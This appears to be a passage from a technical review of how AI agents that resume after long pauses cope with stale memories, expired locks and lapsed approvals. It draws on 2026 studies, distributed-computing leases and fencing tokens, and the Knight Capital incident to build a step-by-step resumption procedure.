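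CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, settles such conflicts when the new message arrives. A model compares the message with older memories and decides whether to keep each one, retire it, replace it, or mark its current value as unknown. It also searches related subjects, so news of a broken leg leads it to reconsider memories about the commute. When answering a question, CUPMEM supplies only active memories as current and labels the rest as history. This raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly because the model got better at noticing conflicts and rejecting outdated premises. On tests of whether the model changed its behaviour, which matters most for an agent, CUPMEM reached 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

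Two things make the scores harder to interpret. *Presentation, Not Mechanism* warns that a structured memory often gives the model a tidier prompt as well as better-managed facts, and either could raise its score. CUPMEM changed both. Some of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. An agent about to post a parcel to Portland should ask the user for their current address, which is safer than keeping or discarding the old one.

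### When the old and new versions are both in the prompt

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm an obsolete fact does when the correct one is next to it. It uses a public benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher number means a newer fact. One statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The instructions explain the numbering, so the right answer is Kyd.

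For 74 questions, the researchers gave each model four statements: the newest version of the fact and three unrelated ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3 14B. Across both models, all 50 errors repeated the obsolete value.

Qwen2.5's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32% when it received up to 512 tokens of retrieved statements instead of 64, even though the newest statement was included every time. A resumed agent that loads its whole history to be safe could therefore do worse than one that loads a few current items.

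The obsolete values in this benchmark, such as Beaumarchais, are often true in the real world, while the newer ones are made up. The models may have preferred an old value because they had learned it in training, rather than because it came first. The effect could be smaller for an agent's notes about a storeroom, which training wouldn't have covered, but just as large for notes about officials or software versions.

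### Should a rule or the model pick the newest version?

If models pick the wrong version, one remedy is to let ordinary code choose instead. Reddy and Challaram (2026) argue for this in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, using the same benchmark. A model lists every statement that answers the question, and a line of code picks the one with the highest number. On average, this method scored 10.8 percentage points higher than a model that answered directly.

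The revised version, now called *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, weakens the argument for code. It adds a comparison in which a model makes the list and a model also picks the newest item from it. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy on 100 questions at each of four history lengths.

| Method | Average | Longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
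| Model lists candidates, model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists candidates, code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Code was only 2 points better than the model at picking the newest item, and no better on the longest history. Most of the gain over the direct method came from listing the candidates first, so the model can evidently compare two numbers once the other material is removed. This estimate is rough because the direct method also used a different prompt and a more random output setting.

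Code still has practical advantages, because it takes little compute and a developer can test it. But it has to identify which notes concern the same fact, which is the harder problem. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) studied a memory that files each fact under a label, such as the time of the daily meeting with Alex, and retires the old value when a new one arrives under that label. With correct labels, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the memory did not retire old values.

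The results got worse when language models assigned the labels. A simple rule missed 245 updates but never filed one under the wrong label, and 78.1% of its prompts had the current value and no outdated or wrong-person value. Four language models missed at most 25 updates each but misfiled 13 to 93, and only 56% to 64% of their prompts met that standard. A missed update leaves both values in the prompt, so the agent may still choose correctly, but a misfiled one removes a fact that was still true and gives the agent no sign that anything is missing. A memory system should therefore keep two notes separate when it is unsure whether they concern the same thing.

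On more natural conversations from another benchmark, no method gave matching labels to more than 6.2% of the updates, so the rule that worked perfectly in the controlled test rarely applied.

The newest value may also be wrong. *MemTxn* (2026) uses a newest-wins rule but notes that the rule orders values by time and does not establish which is true. In *MoM* (2026), two reports place an object in different locations, and nothing shows which is more recent or reliable. A store that keeps only the last report gives one confident answer, which is right half the time. *MoM*'s system records both reports and flags the conflict until a later check settles it. After that check, the system answered 97.9% of questions correctly.

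Code works better when items have reliable dates and clear labels, as bookings and software versions do. For loose notes, a model has to judge which ones belong together, and "can't tell" should be an allowed answer.

### Following the consequences of a change

When a saved item turns out to be false, the agent also has to reconsider whatever it based on that item. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records these links. In its example, an agent has a note that a hotel has rooms, a conclusion that the hotel suits the trip, and a decision to book it. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the note as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as history. It doesn't change a note about a similar hotel, because the decision didn't depend on it. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which withdrew a conclusion when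 its justification failed.

In a test of 100 invented cases with three questions each, PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. But following the links accounted for little of that difference. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing a separate step that checks each question for an outdated premise had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 99% to 83%.

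The test was also easy because the researchers supplied the links between notes, so PACMI didn't have to find them, and each case had only six notes, most of which fitted in the prompt anyway. Following links might help more in a large store, but the study didn't test one.

A method that overwrote old notes answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, because it had deleted the answers. The office agent should instead keep the old count and label it as outdated. In October, it may need to know what the storeroom held in January to explain why it promised six cartridges.

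*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* applies the same idea just before an action. Its method, PlanFence, traces the plan back to its inputs and requests the current value of each input from its owner. It releases the action if nothing has changed, and otherwise allows one new attempt at planning or blocks the action. An agent can only do this if it saved the plan's sources along with the plan before the pause.

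### When nothing arrives to correct the memory

In STALE, the user mentions the broken leg, and in PACMI, news arrives about the hotel. An agent resuming after a pause may get no such update. The office agent resumes with a count of 12 toner cartridges and no message that any have been used, because nobody thinks to tell an agent each time they change one. Better handling of conflicting information can't help when the agent has only the old information. The agent has to check the current state itself, and it usually can't check everything.

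*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how models use a limited number of checks. An agent inherits six one-line notes and has to respond to a competitor's price cut. One note reports that a targeted discount lost customers and must not be repeated. A newer record has withdrawn that ban, but the note is unchanged. Before acting, the agent may look up the records behind two of the six notes. Checking the discount note reveals the newer record.

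The main experiment used six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They looked up the ban's record in only about one case in five, and their decision followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 cases. In all 32 cases where their own lookups led to the newer record, they followed it. Replacing one of their two lookups with a lookup of the ban's record raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 of 150 to 145. Ten other models showed the same pattern, although they did somewhat better on their own.

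Having too few lookups was a large part of the problem. In a related set of notes, models looked up the ban 17.0% of the time when they had two lookups and 88.7% when they had four. A one-sentence rule telling models to prefer notes that state a limit on something they might do also helped. With two lookups, it raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89.3 percentage points. Adding the date of the latest record to each note had no material effect, though this was inconclusive. That result fits the earlier finding that agents make poor use of timestamps.

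In all of these errors, the agents were too cautious, avoiding a discount that was now allowed. The experiment did not cover the more dangerous case, where someone has withdrawn a permission. It also made checking unusually easy, since a single request always returned the correction.

An agent could leave itself a note about what to check first. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) shows that the wording of such a note matters a great deal, and that its effect varies by model. With one lookup available, Claude Opus 5 checked the intended record in 0 of 40 cases when the note gave only the record's ID, in 40 of 40 when the note described what kind of record to check, and in 0 of 40 when the note gave the description followed by the ID. The GPT-5.6 models followed both the ID and the description. In a later experiment, the description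 moved Opus 5's decisions towards the current record and Claude Fable 5.1's away from it. Developers should test such notes on the model that will read them, and retest them if the model changes during the pause.

### When a check is worth its cost

The rule for deciding when to search the web also works for saved items. It needs the chance that an item has changed, and a half-life is a convenient way to express this. If stock counts have a half-life of six months, half of them have changed after six months and three quarters after a year. For an item with half-life h that the agent last confirmed a time t ago,

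p(changed) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

and the agent should check when

p(changed) × loss > cost of checking

Suppose the agent confirmed every item just before a nine-month pause, acting on a changed item costs $200, and a check costs $3. For a half-life of six months, p(changed) = 1 − 2^(−9/6), or about 65%, and the expected loss is about $129, so the agent should check. For a half-life of fifty years, p(changed) is about 1% and the expected loss is about $2, so it can skip the check. The half-lives are guesses, and the last column of the table uses them to show how long after the last confirmation the expected loss exceeds the cost of a check.

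| Item | Half-life | Chance of a change in nine months | Expected loss | Check pays after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in a volatile market | 1 month | 99.8% | $200 | 16 hours |
| Stock count | 6 months | 65% | $129 | 4 days |
| Name of a contact at the supplier | 3 years | 16% | $32 | 24 days |
| Address of the town hall | 50 years | 1% | $2 | 13 months |

The possible loss matters as much as the age of the note. If a mistake about the town hall's address would cost $2,000, the expected loss rises to about $21 and the check is worthwhile. An agent that can make only a few checks should start with the items that have the highest expected loss per dollar spent on checking. These would usually be notes about bans and limits, which the models in Nakayashiki's experiment neglected.

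The rule makes several assumptions:

- The item was correct when the agent last confirmed it, and t counts from then. A price that the agent looked up three months before it stopped is a year old after a nine-month pause.
- The chance of a change is the same every month, which is as wrong for budgets and school timetables as it is for elections. If an item has an expiry date, the agent should use the date.
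- Items change independently. If the Leeds office closes, its address, its contact person and the delivery plan all become useless together, and one check can cover all of them.
- Acting on a changed item always costs the full loss, and a check always prevents it. Neither is certain. If the agent used the newer value only 44.6% of the time, as Qwen2.5 did with both versions in front of it, checking the stock count would save about $58 instead of $129.
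- Somebody has a reasonable idea of the half-life.

The last assumption, the half-life, can be a rough estimate. If the loss is $200 and a check costs $3, checking after nine months is worthwhile for any half-life below about 34 years. An agent that can't tell whether stock counts have a half-life of three months or three years should therefore check in either case.

Memory systems already use half-lives for a different purpose. Deng and Sinchaisri's system uses them to rank recent facts higher, with the same 30-day half-life for every kind of fact. Zhang and Choi's predicted lifetimes for facts are closer to this rule. No published study seems to have tested the full rule, with losses and costs, on an agent that resumes after a pause.

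### Locks that expire

An agent that has checked its facts also needs the right to act, and that right can lapse. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on several machines at once, have worked on this problem for decades, because any machine can stall or crash while it holds something the others need.

In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases for machines that keep copies of shared files. A lease is a right that lasts for a fixed time unless its holder renews it. If the holder crashes, other machines have to wait only until the lease runs out. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that run laboratory instruments, also uses leases. An agent that stops renewing its lease loses the instrument, so a crashed agent can't block it forever.

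Martin Kleppmann's 2016 article on distributed locking describes a problem that occurs when a lease holder pauses instead of crashing. A program gets a lease on a file, prepares a change and then stalls. The lease expires, and a second program acquires the lease and edits the file. The first program then resumes where it left off, with no sign that any time has passed, and overwrites the second program's work. Checking the lease just before writing makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the program can still stall between the check and the write.

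Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lease. The program sends its token with every write, and the storage system remembers the highest token it has seen:

accept the write only if its token ≥ highest token seen

Suppose the office agent held token 41 for the inventory sheet when it stopped, and a colleague's agent has since edited the sheet with token 42. When the office agent resumes and tries to write with token 41, the storage system rejects the change. This is the most dependable protection in this section for the cases it covers, because it doesn't require the agent to know the date, notice the pause or make a good decision.

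Checking tokens doesn't stop every outdated write. If nobody else took the lock in nine months, 41 is still the highest token, and the storage system accepts the write however outdated its numbers are. The storage system or lock service should therefore also enforce the expiry date by its own clock. Many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email, go to systems that don't check tokens at all. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), which applies leases and fencing to agents, stresses that an expired lease does not reverse an action already sent, and that a new token is no evidence that the earlier action failed. An agent that stopped just after placing an order has to check whether the order went through.

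*LeaseGuard* (2026) puts such checks in software that sits between a model and its tools. Before an action runs, the software identifies the exact file or process the action would affect, looks for leases on it, and checks whether each leaseholder is still working properly. It can then allow the action, limit it, or reply with an alternative or a request to wait. If it can't identify the target, it refuses the action.

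### Approvals that lapse or get used twice

An approval is harder to protect than a lock because it is a sentence in a transcript, usually with no number or expiry date. When the manager agreed to spend $840 on toner, she had a price, a quantity and a budget in mind, and she probably didn't mean her consent to last until October. The agent can't recover those conditions from the word "yes", so host software should save the approved amount, the purpose and an expiry date when someone gives approval.

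In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memories, an approval expires after a set period, and the user has to confirm it again before the agent can rely on it. Each confirmation covers the whole of the next period, so the user doesn't face the same question at every step. The paper presents this as an extension that still needs a proof.

A resumed agent can also use a valid approval more than once. Xu, Fan and colleagues call this semantic replay in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026). Suppose the office agent orders the toner and crashes before it saves the result. After the restart, its record shows an approval but no order, so it requests a new authorisation token and orders again. Single-use tokens don't prevent this, because the agent gets a second token for the same approval.

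The researchers tested this in scenarios that included crashes, retries and delegation to other agents. Single-use tokens did not prevent the second order. Two systems did prevent it, and both kept a lasting record of how often the agent had used each approval. The receiving system also has to recognise a repeated request, for example by its order number, and ignore it. The host software and the supplier have to handle this because the crash damaged the agent's own memory.

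### Dormant code at Knight Capital

A saved instruction can become dangerous when the system around it changes, even if the instruction stays the same. In the best-known example, which did not involve AI, the large US stock trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, after it accidentally reactivated code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

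Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and relied on a counter to stop once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a setting that switches a feature on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, so the flag still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

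When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and, without a working counter, didn't stop. Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused the flag to start Power Peg there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

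The old code did what it had always done, but the position of the counter and the meaning of the flag had changed. A resumed agent faces the same risk if someone reused a setting, a folder name or a project code while it was paused. An agent that checked only whether its saved command still ran would have found nothing wrong on the eighth server.

### An order of steps for resuming

The steps below put these precautions in order. Researchers have tested some of them separately, but nobody seems to have tested the full sequence on an agent that had been paused for months.

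1. Read a trusted clock. The reading should come through the host software, from a source that users and web pages can't change. Most of the models in Su and colleagues' simulated pauses did look up the date.

2. Compute the pause. The host software can subtract the time of the agent's last step from the present time. The elapsed time alone barely helped the agents in TicToc, so the agent needs the next steps as well.

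3. Mark saved items by age, counting from when the agent last confirmed each one. Anything past its date should carry a plain statement that it has expired. Such statements worked in Su and colleagues' tests, whereas Nakayashiki's bare dates had no material effect.

4. Re-read what matters, starting with the highest expected loss. This includes the inputs to the next action, any standing limits, and the result of whatever the agent was doing when it stopped. Nakayashiki's experiments support this step most directly. The new values should replace the old ones in the prompt, with the old ones kept elsewhere as history. When Deng and Sinchaisri told a small model to use the most recent entry, it gave the current value in 65.4% of cases. When they removed the outdated entries, it did so in 84.2%.

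5. Renew authority. The agent should get new credentials and locks and ask again for any approval that has expired or whose conditions have changed, showing the manager the current price and quantity. Xu and colleagues tested protection against using an approval twice, but no study seems to have tested whether agents ask again after a long pause.

6. Act, with the current fencing token and an order number that lets the supplier ignore a repeat. If the manager took two weeks to reply in step 5, the agent has been through another pause, and it should go back to the clock first.
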